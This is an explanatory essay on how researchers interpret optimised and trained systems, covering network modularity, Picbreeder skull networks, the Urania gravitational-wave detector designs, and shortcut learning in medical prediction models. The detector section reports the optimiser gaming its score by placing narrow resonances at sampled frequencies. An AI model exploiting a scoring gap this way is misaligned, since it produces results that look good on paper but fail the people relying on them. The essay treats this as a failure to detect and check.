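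After 25,000 generations, the networks with a wiring cost were much more modular. The standard measure, Q, compares the number of connections inside a network's most clearly separated clusters with the number expected by chance. Q was 0.42 with the cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs fell into different clusters in 56% of runs with the cost and in none without it. But clustered wiring doesn't prove that the clusters have separate jobs, because the cost also raised Q on a task that needed all the inputs at once. A stricter test is whether the network contains one unit whose output is always the correct answer to the question about the left side and another that does the same for the right. Networks passed this test in 39% of runs with the cost and in none without it.

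Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity, and found that both tangled and modular networks could perform perfectly. Selecting for performance alone therefore does not favor modular networks. When the task changed from reporting a pattern on both sides to reporting one on *either* side, perfect networks that had evolved with the connection cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for those that had evolved without it. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that a connection cost also leads modules to form a hierarchy, which speeds up adaptation further.

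These results show that selection does not always produce tangled solutions, which is consistent with the philosophers' claim that it *can* produce them. In the conference version, Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen call their argument conditional and doubt that we can learn much about behaviour in an environment from small logic tasks. They tried changing Robby's world in stages, starting with no walls, then adding outer walls, then obstacles. This sped up learning, but it often removed so much variety from the population that the search could no longer reach the best score on the main task.

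### Two networks that draw the same skull

If tangled and modular solutions can score equally well, the clearest way to see what modularity changes is to compare two solutions with the same outputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two that produce the same picture of a skull.

The skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network draws each picture by taking the coordinates of each pixel and its distance from the centre, and returning a colour. The site showed a user 15 pictures at a time, the user chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the parents' networks to make the next 15. The networks started small and gained units and connections over the generations. Users had no fixed target and could continue breeding pictures that others had published.

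Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in standard layers without changing its computation. They then gave the same layers random weights and trained them by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, using all the pixels of a 256 by 256 image for 100,000 steps. The two pictures look identical. Such a small case is useful because one image can show the network's whole behaviour, and the activity of each unit inside it can also be shown as an image.

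In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. The researchers then varied single weights to see how the picture changed. In the bred network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and nearly always breaks the symmetry. Networks for pictures of a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. In the bred apple network, one weight swings the stem around, whereas in the trained one, a weight that changes the size of the fruit also changes the stem.

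Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle a single regularity, such as the match between the two halves of the skull. It is entangled because mechanisms for unrelated features interfere with each other. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large language models. The ideal opposite, a *unified factored representation*, has one mechanism for each regularity and separate mechanisms for independent features.

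Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network was orderly in a way that single units don't reveal, for instance with each feature corresponding to a combination of units. They redrew the units' activity along the directions in which it varied most, but it looked only slightly tidier. When they changed several weights at once in random directions, the bred skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one still became incoherent. Networks trained with a more common type of unit showed the same disorder.

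The hypothesis does not say that evolution always produces tidier solutions than gradient descent. Robby's strategies also evolved, but towards a fixed score. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Picbreeder's algorithm had to reproduce given pictures without people choosing which images to breed. It produced networks with more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target matters more than the algorithm. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later changes could build on the symmetry. But Picbreeder differs from ordinary training in that people make the choices, there is no target and the networks grow gradually, and comparing the two skulls can't separate the effects of these differences.

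The evidence is also narrow in other ways. It covers three pictures, and the researchers judged representations to be "fractured" largely by looking at images, although they have published every weight change so that others can judge. More important for predicting failures, the two skull networks agree on practically every input, so neither fails where the other succeeds. They differ only when their weights are changed, so the experiment is mainly evidence about what happens when people modify a network or train it further. In the terms of *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), two representations can be equivalent under observation but disagree under intervention.

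Kumar and colleagues use examples from large models to connect this with errors on new inputs. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. An image generator from 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. The researchers take these errors as a sign of separate mechanisms for what should be one skill. A single mechanism that works less reliably on unfamiliar material could also explain them. GPT-4 got the animals right, but the researchers point out that this doesn't show its interior had become unified, since the trained skull network also produces a perfect image from a fractured interior. Mistakes in the output don't establish that the interior is fractured either, so someone has to examine the interior to find out.

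### Training the tidy network further

Two papers from November 2026 test consequences of the idea. Networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, suspected that entanglement was partly responsible. Their simplest case is the V-shaped function |x|, which a network can represent as

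f(x) = k · (max(0, x) + max(0, −x)) = k|x|

Here one weight, k, sets the slope of both arms. If training on positive x alone changes k, the left arm's slope changes too, and training back to the old slope restores both arms.

Lehman and Stanley built networks by hand to respect the symmetry and trained others from scratch. They then repeatedly trained each network to a new slope and back, using only x ≥ 0, and measured how much its output for negative x got worse. The hand-built networks forgot much less, and so did bred picture networks in a similar test. This advantage depends on the new examples fitting the network's organisation. Examples that break the symmetry can eliminate the advantage, and so can too large a change in slope. A network with separate arms for positive and negative x would also do well, because training one arm would not change the other. The test is therefore better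 evidence that entanglement causes harm than that fracture does.

The other paper, *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), tries to produce tidier networks by gradient descent. It trains a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity. The first network is trained both to do its task and to keep its activity easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular units. On division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96, the method let a small network built like a language model reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual training steps.

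This is evidence against the view that tidy networks require people to breed them. It is also some evidence that regular internals are associated with success on new inputs, which the skulls could not provide. However, Lehman and Stanley co-wrote all three papers, and the tasks are still small. Sheppard and colleagues mention other work from 2026 that uses image-analysis tools to measure how irregular picture networks are, which would make the verdict depend less on judging by eye.

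### Explaining an optimiser's output

Robby's marker trick was hard to find because it lies in a group of rules, and there are far too many groups to inspect by hand. Some optimisation researchers use a computer to look for such groups. *Mining Potentially Explanatory Patterns via Partial Solutions* (Catalano, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) calls them *partial solutions*. A partial solution fixes some of a candidate's values and leaves the rest open. For example, 0\*\*1 covers 0001, 0011, 0101 and 0111.

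Their program starts from a large collection of scored candidates and rates each pattern in three ways. Simplicity counts the open positions. Mean fitness is the average score of the candidates that contain the pattern. Atomicity measures whether the fixed values need each other. For each fixed value, the program calculates

c = p · ln(p / (p₁p₂))

where p is the share of the collection's total score that belongs to candidates with the whole pattern, p₁ the share for candidates with that one value, and p₂ the share for candidates with the rest of the pattern. (The lowest score in the collection counts as zero.) If the value contributes independently of the rest, p = p₁p₂ and c is zero. Atomicity is the smallest c in the pattern.

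One of the test problems shows why all three are necessary. Candidates are strings of 20 bits in five groups of four, and the score is the number of groups that consist entirely of 1s. A random string scores 5/16, or about 0.31, on average. In a very large random collection, the formulas give these values:

| Pattern fixes | Mean fitness | Atomicity |
|---|---|---|
| three 1s in one group | 0.75 | 0.067 |
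| one whole group of 1s | 1.25 | 0.082 |
| two whole groups of 1s | 2.19 | 0.002 |

Mean fitness alone would favour ever longer patterns. Atomicity falls sharply when a pattern joins two unrelated groups, so together the measures correctly favour the single group. With 10,000 random candidates, the best version of the program found all five groups in each of 100 runs. It also succeeded in 94% of runs when groups overlapped, and in 93% on a deceptive problem, where adding 0s to a group raises the score but a group of all 1s scores highest. On the deceptive problem, an ordinary genetic algorithm almost never found the best string, but assembling candidates from the mined patterns found it in nearly every run, given enough evaluations.

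Candidates that had evolved were a worse source of patterns than random ones. On the deceptive problem, the success rate fell from 93% with random candidates to 51% with candidates that had evolved for ten generations. Catalano and colleagues suggest that useless features had spread by occurring alongside useful ones. So a feature shared by all the winners of a search may contribute nothing to their success.

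The method could in principle identify Robby's marker rules as a group that contributes more together than separately. But Catalano and colleagues have so far tested it only on problems whose patterns they already knew, and rating a pattern took 50 to 100 times as long as scoring a candidate. A partial solution also explains a score only under the conditions that the collection covers, so it would not have revealed how adding walls affects Robby unless some of the scored trials had included walls.

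Another approach uses the history of the search, as Thompson and Layzell did when they examined their circuit's ancestors. *Explainability of Non-Deterministic Solvers* (Fyvie, 2024) treats the successive populations as a path and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the candidates vary most. At each stage of the search, it treats the variables that contribute most to those directions as important. Fyvie also uses the method to show how different algorithms behave on the same problem. This helps explain the algorithms, but it means that a variable's apparent importance may partly reflect how the algorithm searches and not what makes the solution good.

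Engineers differ in which explanation they want. In *Performance and Explainability Requirements of Evolutionary Algorithms in Real-World Physics-Informed Optimization*, Stegherr, Heider and colleagues (2026) found that specialists in five applications, including robot arms, composite materials and medical imaging, all wanted some account of how the results came about. For a simulation of a drawing robot, the specialists mainly wanted to know how much of the search space the algorithm had explored, so that they could judge whether a much better solution was likely to exist. They did not need information about robustness. Stegherr and colleagues knew of no one who had applied the available methods to a complex real-world problem, although Fyvie had analysed a staff-rostering problem.

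## Gravitational-wave detectors designed by an optimiser

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects ripples in space-time by sending laser light along two arms, each four kilometres long, and comparing the light that returns. A passing wave changes the length of an arm by less than the width of a proton. Physicists spent decades refining the arrangement of mirrors. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used an optimiser called Urania to search for better arrangements. In 2025, in *Physical Review X*, they published 50 designs that beat a leading human design in simulation. Urania worked only in simulation, so its designs can't depend on the quirks of one physical device, as Thompson's circuit did. The designs specify every mirror and distance, but physicists have explained only a few of them.

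### A grid that contains many detectors

A beamsplitter is a mirror that reflects some light and passes the rest. Eight mirrors and beamsplitters can be laid out as an interferometer in more than a billion ways, not counting the choice of distances and reflectivities. Gradient descent can't search these layouts directly, because it works by changing quantities in small steps, and a mirror is either there or not.

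Krenn, Drori and Adhikari avoided this problem by using a large grid called a quasi-universal interferometer. Each cell holds a beamsplitter, up to four mirrors and sometimes a Faraday isolator, a one-way valve for light. Lasers, detectors and squeezers sit around the edges. The squeezers supply light with less quantum noise in one property and more in another. An optic with a reflectivity of 0 has no effect, and one with a reflectivity of 1 is an ordinary mirror, so varying the reflectivity between 0 and 1 changes the layout gradually. With the right settings, the grid reproduces LIGO's layout. Large grids have several hundred adjustable numbers.

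A program called Finesse, which LIGO physicists developed, then simulates the design. It calculates S(f), the weakest gravitational wave that the design could detect at frequency f, so lower is better. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, write the loss for a later version of the search as

L = (1/N) Σ log S(fᵢ) + penalties

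where the sum runs over N sample frequencies. The penalties rise steeply when an optic carries more light than it can withstand, or when more than 10 milliwatts reaches a detector. Without them, the search could buy sensitivity with impossible amounts of light. Fewer than 5% of randomly set grids stay within the limits.

Urania keeps a pool of designs, picks one, favouring high scorers, and adjusts all of that design's parameters to lower the loss. The simulator, Finesse, doesn't calculate gradients, so the optimiser estimates them by running it repeatedly. The project took more than a million CPU-hours, which is over a century on a single processor core.

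### The gains in each band

The human design was LIGO Voyager, a proposed upgrade that would keep the four-kilometre arms. The researchers also optimised Voyager's settings, so that any remaining advantage would come from the new layout, not from better tuning.

Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page from Adhikari's group, gives the gains as the volume of space in which a detector could pick up a certain kind of event. A detector that is k times as sensitive can detect events k times as far away, so it covers k³ times the volume. The largest gain is for the trembling of neutron stars just after they merge, at 800 Hz to 3 kHz, where the best design covers about 50 times Voyager's volume and so is about 3.7 times as sensitive. Broadband designs, for merging black holes at 20 Hz to 5 kHz, cover two to five times Voyager's volume. They gain mainly for black holes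 below about 70 solar masses, but a separate search at 10 to 30 Hz found designs that can detect heavier ones from further away. Other designs outperform Voyager at 200 Hz to 1 kHz, where physicists expect signals from supernovae.

Adhikari's estimate in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* is more modest. He estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known of the optimiser's ideas. That would have increased the volume of space it could observe by a third to a half.

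### Removing the parts that do nothing

An optimised grid is full of optics that contribute nothing, because the loss doesn't penalise extra parts. Urania therefore sets the transmission of each optic in turn to its maximum or minimum, and keeps the new setting if the sensitivity barely changes. It also tries deleting the spaces between optics. This usually eliminates most of the lasers and squeezers.

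Thompson's program clamped cells in much the same way, but clamping a cell on the chip also altered its surroundings. Ablation is cleaner in a simulator, where changing one number has effects only through the simulated light.

The researchers did the rest by hand. If a section of the grid carried laser light but almost no signal, they replaced it with a laser of the same strength and phase. Some pairs of mirrors only shifted the phase of the light, and a single mirror in the right position could have the same effect. They then optimised the smaller design again.

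Simplifying a design shows which parts matter, but not how they work together. In *ADAPT for Science*, Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to choose starting points and rewrite the optimisation procedure for similar grids. On eight layouts that the agents had not seen, the average loss was 55% lower than with the best standard optimiser. In one of the resulting designs, three branches of the optics contribute almost nothing. Feng and colleagues call this simplification physically interpretable. It makes the design smaller, but someone would still have to work out why the other branches do so well.

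### A design that physicists understood

The broadband design is one of three that the researchers simplified by hand and then explained. Its two arms meet at a corner beamsplitter that transmits only 4.8% of the light and reflects nearly all the rest. Most of the light returning from the far end of one arm therefore goes into the other, so the two arms act as a single L-shaped cavity. Lasers feed the cavity from two sides.

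A gravitational wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other by the same amount. Their combined length stays the same, so the trapped laser light remains in step with itself and stays intense. But the difference in their lengths changes, and light carrying that signal leaves through the beamsplitter where the arms meet.

When the researchers removed the optics between the corner and the detector, the design responded like a Michelson interferometer, the type on which LIGO is based. When they replaced the L-shaped part with Voyager's arms, the full design's response stayed the same, so the L shape is not what makes this design more sensitive. The L shape's advantage is that engineers would have one fewer length to hold steady. Physicists had already proposed similar layouts, and a tabletop experiment on one of them confirmed the Michelson-like response.

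The improvement at low frequencies comes from the way the light is read out. Laser light has small random variations in strength, a₁, and in phase, a₂. Variations in strength push the mirrors about, and the movement of the mirrors changes the phase. Leaving out delays, the light that comes out has

b₁ = a₁
b₂ = a₂ − K·a₁ + s

where s is the signal and K measures how strongly the light moves the mirrors. K is large at low frequencies, because a slow push moves a mirror further than a quick one. An ordinary detector reads b₂, so its noise includes K·a₁. A detector that reads the right mixture of the two gets

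b₂ + K·b₁ = a₂ + s

and the noise from the moving mirrors cancels. Since K varies with frequency, the mixture has to vary too, and a three-kilometre filter cavity on the way to the detector takes care of this.

The main evidence for this account is that, in the simulation, variations in strength hardly reach the detector at any frequency. Russian physicists had worked out the underlying principles decades earlier, according to Quanta Magazine, but nobody had pursued them experimentally. Urania's version adds a small leak of light from the filter back into the interferometer. Closing the leak lowers the simulated sensitivity at 30 Hz by a factor of 1.4.

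The cancellation also has a weakness, because it works only if the a₁ in b₁ and the a₁ in b₂ are the same random variation. Where mirrors absorb or scatter light, new quantum noise enters that is unrelated to a₁ and can't cancel. A physicist who knows the mechanism can therefore expect the low-frequency gain to be vulnerable to losses in the filter, without simulating every possible loss.

In the supernova design, the researchers gave every mirror infinite mass, which would be impossible in a laboratory, so that light could no longer move the mirrors. They changed nothing else. The signal fell by a factor of about a thousand, while the quantum noise fell only slightly. This intervention is close to Woodward's ideal of a change that acts through only one route, and its result shows that the design uses the push of light on its mirrors, some of which weigh ten grams, to amplify the signal.

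### The designs that remain unexplained

The third design, for observing neutron stars after a merger, was the least intuitive of the three. To make it simple enough to analyse, the researchers accepted half the sensitivity of the best-scoring version, so the detector they explained can observe only about an eighth of the volume of space.

Even the partial successes took a long time. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first outputs were too complicated for people to understand, with no symmetry or beauty, and that the design with the three-kilometre ring took months to understand. Most of the 50 designs have not been analysed in this way. According to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, many of the optimiser's techniques are still "completely alien" to the researchers, who have published all 50 designs so that others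 can study them.

In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and the philosopher Heather Champion (2026) give a bleaker account. They write that after half a year of analysis the team could compute what the designs would do, by hand or with software, but "failed to understand why they worked". This is hard to reconcile with the three explanations above. Krenn and Champion may be referring to the many other designs, or they may mean that the team found mechanisms in individual designs but no general principle that a physicist could use to invent the next one.

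### Where the designs could fail

One failure came from the scoring. The program can calculate the continuous curve S(f) only at sample frequencies. Urania used 100 because, with fewer, it found designs with extremely narrow resonances at exactly the sampled frequencies. Such a detector would score very well but be nearly useless for real signals, which spread over many frequencies.

The loss averages the logarithm of the sensitivity over the sample frequencies, so the search can improve its score by placing a resonance at one of them. With ten sample frequencies, a resonance that makes the detector a thousand times as sensitive at one of them counts as much as an improvement by a factor of 1000^(1/10), or about 2, at all ten. With 100 sample frequencies, the same resonance counts only as much as a 7% improvement across the band. A finer grid therefore greatly reduces the gain from such a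 resonance but doesn't rule it out. Recalculating the curve at frequencies that the search never used is a simple further check, and it requires no understanding of the design.

Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues faced a similar problem when they trained a neural network to stand in for the slow simulator, Finesse. An optimiser that searches for the network's best predictions will also find designs for which those predictions are wrong. The team therefore ran the proposed designs through Finesse, added the results to the training data and repeated the process for five rounds. On a grid with 169 parameters, their method reached a given sensitivity in under three and a half hours, compared with more than 32 hours for the simulator alone. The repeated checks correct the network's errors, but correcting errors in Finesse itself would require a real instrument.

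The score also left out some physics. It covered quantum noise and laser fluctuations, but only some of the published designs took account of heat and ground vibration. The researchers calculated that their simplified designs had unacceptably high thermal noise, because the search had used very short cavities. In a short cavity the beam makes a small spot on each mirror, which averages out less of the random motion of the mirror's coating. They raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised again, but the broadband design still needs better mirror coatings to deliver its full gain at low frequencies. Caltech Experimental Gravity lists other effects that the score omits, including the shifting gravity of the ground near the mirrors and noise from keeping the mirrors aligned, and warns that adding them may change which layouts are best.

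Manufacturing errors are a further risk. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues found that changing a single parameter in a general grid can alter the predicted values by up to ten orders of magnitude. Operators can readjust a real detector's controls, so Krenn, Drori and Adhikari shifted each parameter of their three explained designs by 1% or 0.1%, then retuned the lasers, squeezers and phases. Retuning made up for most of the errors, but the reflectivities of some beamsplitters have to be accurate to about 0.1%. They also disturbed all the parameters at once, 100 times for each design and size of error, which reduced the sensitivity, though not catastrophically. The search objective didn't include robustness, so they had to measure it afterwards, and they suggest including it in future searches.

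Nobody has built any of the 50 designs, so the evidence that they work comes only from calculations. A few could become upgrades to existing observatories if tests succeed, according to *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*.

### A smaller design that physicists could check

Krenn's group had more success in quantum optics, where an experiment fits on a table. Two photons are entangled if they share a single quantum state, so that measuring one gives information about the other even when they are far apart. In the early 1990s, Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed entanglement swapping, a way to entangle photons that have never interacted. The method starts with two entangled pairs, A with B and C with D. Measuring B and C together destroys them and leaves A and D entangled.

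The group's software, PyTheus, represents an experiment as a graph, with points joined by lines that stand for things like photon paths and optical parts. It starts with a graph general enough to include every experiment of a certain size, then adjusts it to reduce the difference, ideally to zero, between the quantum state the experiment produces and the one the researchers want. When Krenn's student Sören Arlt used PyTheus to look for the best way to swap entanglement, the result looked nothing like Zeilinger's design. Krenn told Quanta Magazine he "was convinced that it must be wrong."

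The design was simpler than Zeilinger's and relied on multiphoton interference, an idea from another area. When several photons can produce the same result in two indistinguishable ways, the two possibilities can reinforce or cancel each other. Krenn's team analysed the design mathematically, separately from the software, and confirmed that it would entangle particles with no shared past. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked.

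The photon case was easier for reasons that have little to do with the optimiser. Algebra can settle whether an idealised set-up produces a certain quantum state, whereas a detector's sensitivity depends on many noise sources, and any list of them may be incomplete. A laboratory could also test the photon design without decades of construction.

The graphs also help people understand the results. Theseus, an earlier program from the group, removes every line it can from a graph while keeping the desired state. Krenn and Champion say that people can usually understand what is left immediately. Theseus once found a way to produce entanglement with a signal that announces success. The researchers saw the pattern that made it work and extended it to particles with more than two possible states without running a new search. Being able to extend the pattern is stronger evidence of understanding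 than a plausible explanation of one design.

### Whether a working instrument is enough

Theseus drew on a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. On their view, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculations. Someone who can answer questions about a detector only by running Finesse doesn't meet this standard, however accurate the answers are.

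Krenn has consistently treated understanding as part of the job. In 2025 he said that machines can now find superhuman solutions in science, and that "the task of humans is to understand what the machine has done". In their 2026 essay, Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment, and argue that scientists would still want to know how it made its predictions. But they also expect more cases like the detectors, in which people can confirm that a solution works without fully understanding it.

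The opposing view is that a detector only needs to work. LIGO exists to detect gravitational waves, and a detector that registers them reliably would serve that purpose even if nobody could explain its design. Krenn and Champion point out that software independent of the optimiser can check its designs. Scientists also value results that lack an explanation. For example, the physicist Kyle Cranmer and collaborators used machine learning to find a formula for the density of dark-matter clumps. It fits the data better than a human-made one, although Cranmer says that it lacks "the story about how you get there".

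This view is strongest for something like the Nanjing experiment, which a team can build and test directly. It is weaker for a detector that takes decades to build, because funders would have to commit money based only on a simulation, and the optimiser has already exploited one gap in the scoring. An explanation can show physicists which conditions the gain depends on, such as low losses in the filter cavity, so that they can test those first on a small scale, though it can't guarantee that the simulation is complete. Some understanding is therefore useful even if instruments are all that matters.

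There is less agreement on how to get it. Klimesch and Krenn, in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, argue that new tools for interpretation and analysis will be essential for understanding such designs. Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain a solution to people, answer their questions and set exercises to test what they had learned, though they had seen no practical work on one. Such a teacher could also give convincing but wrong explanations, so physicists would need to test its explanations on designs it had not discussed.

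## Medical models that learned a misleading cue

Hospitals can start using a medical prediction model soon after it is trained, so there may be less time to find its flaws than there is for the gravitational-wave detectors, which nobody has built yet. The model learns from records that contain traces of what doctors did as well as signs of disease. If it relies on those traces, it can do well on every test drawn from the same records and still give dangerous advice. Researchers noticed this in a pneumonia study in the 1990s, and again in chest X-ray networks from 2018 onwards.

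### The rule that asthma lowers the risk

In the mid-1990s, a large project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Cooper and colleagues published a comparison in 1997. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explained why the most accurate method was never used on patients.

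The usual score for such a model is the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The researchers chose logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum to a probability, even though neural networks scored higher. The networks reached 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, and led by about 0.02 on another.

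They did so because of a less accurate method, which produced if-then rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of pneumonia patients in general.

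The models had estimated

P(death | patient's features, usual care)

whereas a doctor deciding whom to send home needs

P(death | patient's features, sent home)

Asthma patients were at low risk with intensive care and at high risk without it. Testing on more records could not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care, so the rule that asthma lowers risk improved the test score. A hospital that followed the model would have sent asthma patients home, without the care that had made the prediction true. This differs from the usual kind of distribution shift because the patients could be the same and only their treatment would change.

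The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They worried about what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get more aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight in that model and change its sign.

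### A second look with a readable model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died. They used a model of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where p is the probability of death, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. The training procedure fits the shapes of the curves, and a doctor can look at each one on a graph. The final model had 46 single features and 10 pairs. Raising the total by 1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7.

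They trained several kinds of model to predict pneumonia deaths, and also to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving:

| Model | People can read it | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Curves only | yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Curves and pairs | yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | no | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
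| Boosted trees | no | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The readable model was at least as accurate as the opaque ones on pneumonia, and as accurate as the best of them on readmission. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s networks scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this pneumonia data, so they would be about as accurate as the readable model.

The asthma pattern reappeared. A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting it removes only asthma's direct contribution. The right value has to come from medical knowledge, because the records contain too little about asthma patients who went without intensive care.

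The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the reason is again earlier and more aggressive care. The rule-based method had not found these patterns in the 1990s. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, adds heart disease and reports the researchers' view that the old neural network had probably learned such patterns without anyone knowing. Fixing only the asthma rule would therefore have left other patients at risk.

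A graph does not show whether a pattern is harmful, though. The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. The risk also jumps at ages 67 and 86, but Caruana and colleagues could only suggest explanations, such as retirement for the first jump and doctors treating the very old differently for the second. A large model is also hard to check in full. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so they examined only its largest terms for three patients.

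### Networks that recognised the hospital

Unlike a table of patient records, an X-ray has no column labelled "asthma" that a doctor can check. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays to test whether neural networks that detect pneumonia work at hospitals where they were not trained. Of these images, 112,120 came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a group of hospitals in Indiana. The neural network used in the study had about seven million weights.

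The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images scored an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both sources combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images when each set was tested alone. The combined score was higher than either separate score because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's, so recognising the hospital was a good way to guess the diagnosis.

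How good can be worked out. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, with ties inside each hospital counting half. Its AUC is

½(1 + a − b)

where a is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and b is the share of other images that do. In the pooled test set a is about 0.91 and b about 0.20, which gives roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

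A separate network correctly identified which hospital produced all but 14 of 30,450 NIH and Mount Sinai test images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right. But when the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Zech and colleagues built five training sets to show that pneumonia networks use such clues. Each set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of them had pneumonia. Only the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied between sets.

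| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, new images from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it tended to do on images from Indiana. This is much stronger evidence than the original drop in accuracy, which could have had many causes. However, the Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, and networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital.

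A model trained at a single hospital can also learn a misleading cue. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned that the machines differed only after inspecting the images by hand.

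### Letters in the corner of a COVID-19 X-ray

In 2020, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). They used 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They built a second dataset from 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images, all from one region of Spain.

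DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on either dataset scored above 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but 0.76 or 0.70 on the other dataset, depending on which dataset was used for training. The researchers found the same gap with simpler networks, and when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers edited the images. In one test, they swapped the left/right markers between a COVID-negative image and a COVID-positive one. The negative image's output rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log-odds, which moves the estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one half. The positive image's output fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of almost 99%, so other features mattered too. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.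 Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the estimate, because patients in the two sources tended to be positioned differently.

Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if it stops working there, and DeGrave and colleagues warn that some will still work, such as guessing a patient's sex to predict infection when one sex is more often infected. Another example is the chest drain, a tube used to treat a collapsed lung. A network that identifies collapsed lungs by detecting drains will do well at any hospital that treats the condition, but it finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. Like the asthma rule, it predicts correctly because of the treatment. It would be least useful in an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains.

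### What studies from 2025 and 2026 find

Models still often perform worse at new hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review from October 2025, covered six recent models and found that all of them did worse on outside data. The sample is small, and most of the drops were slight.

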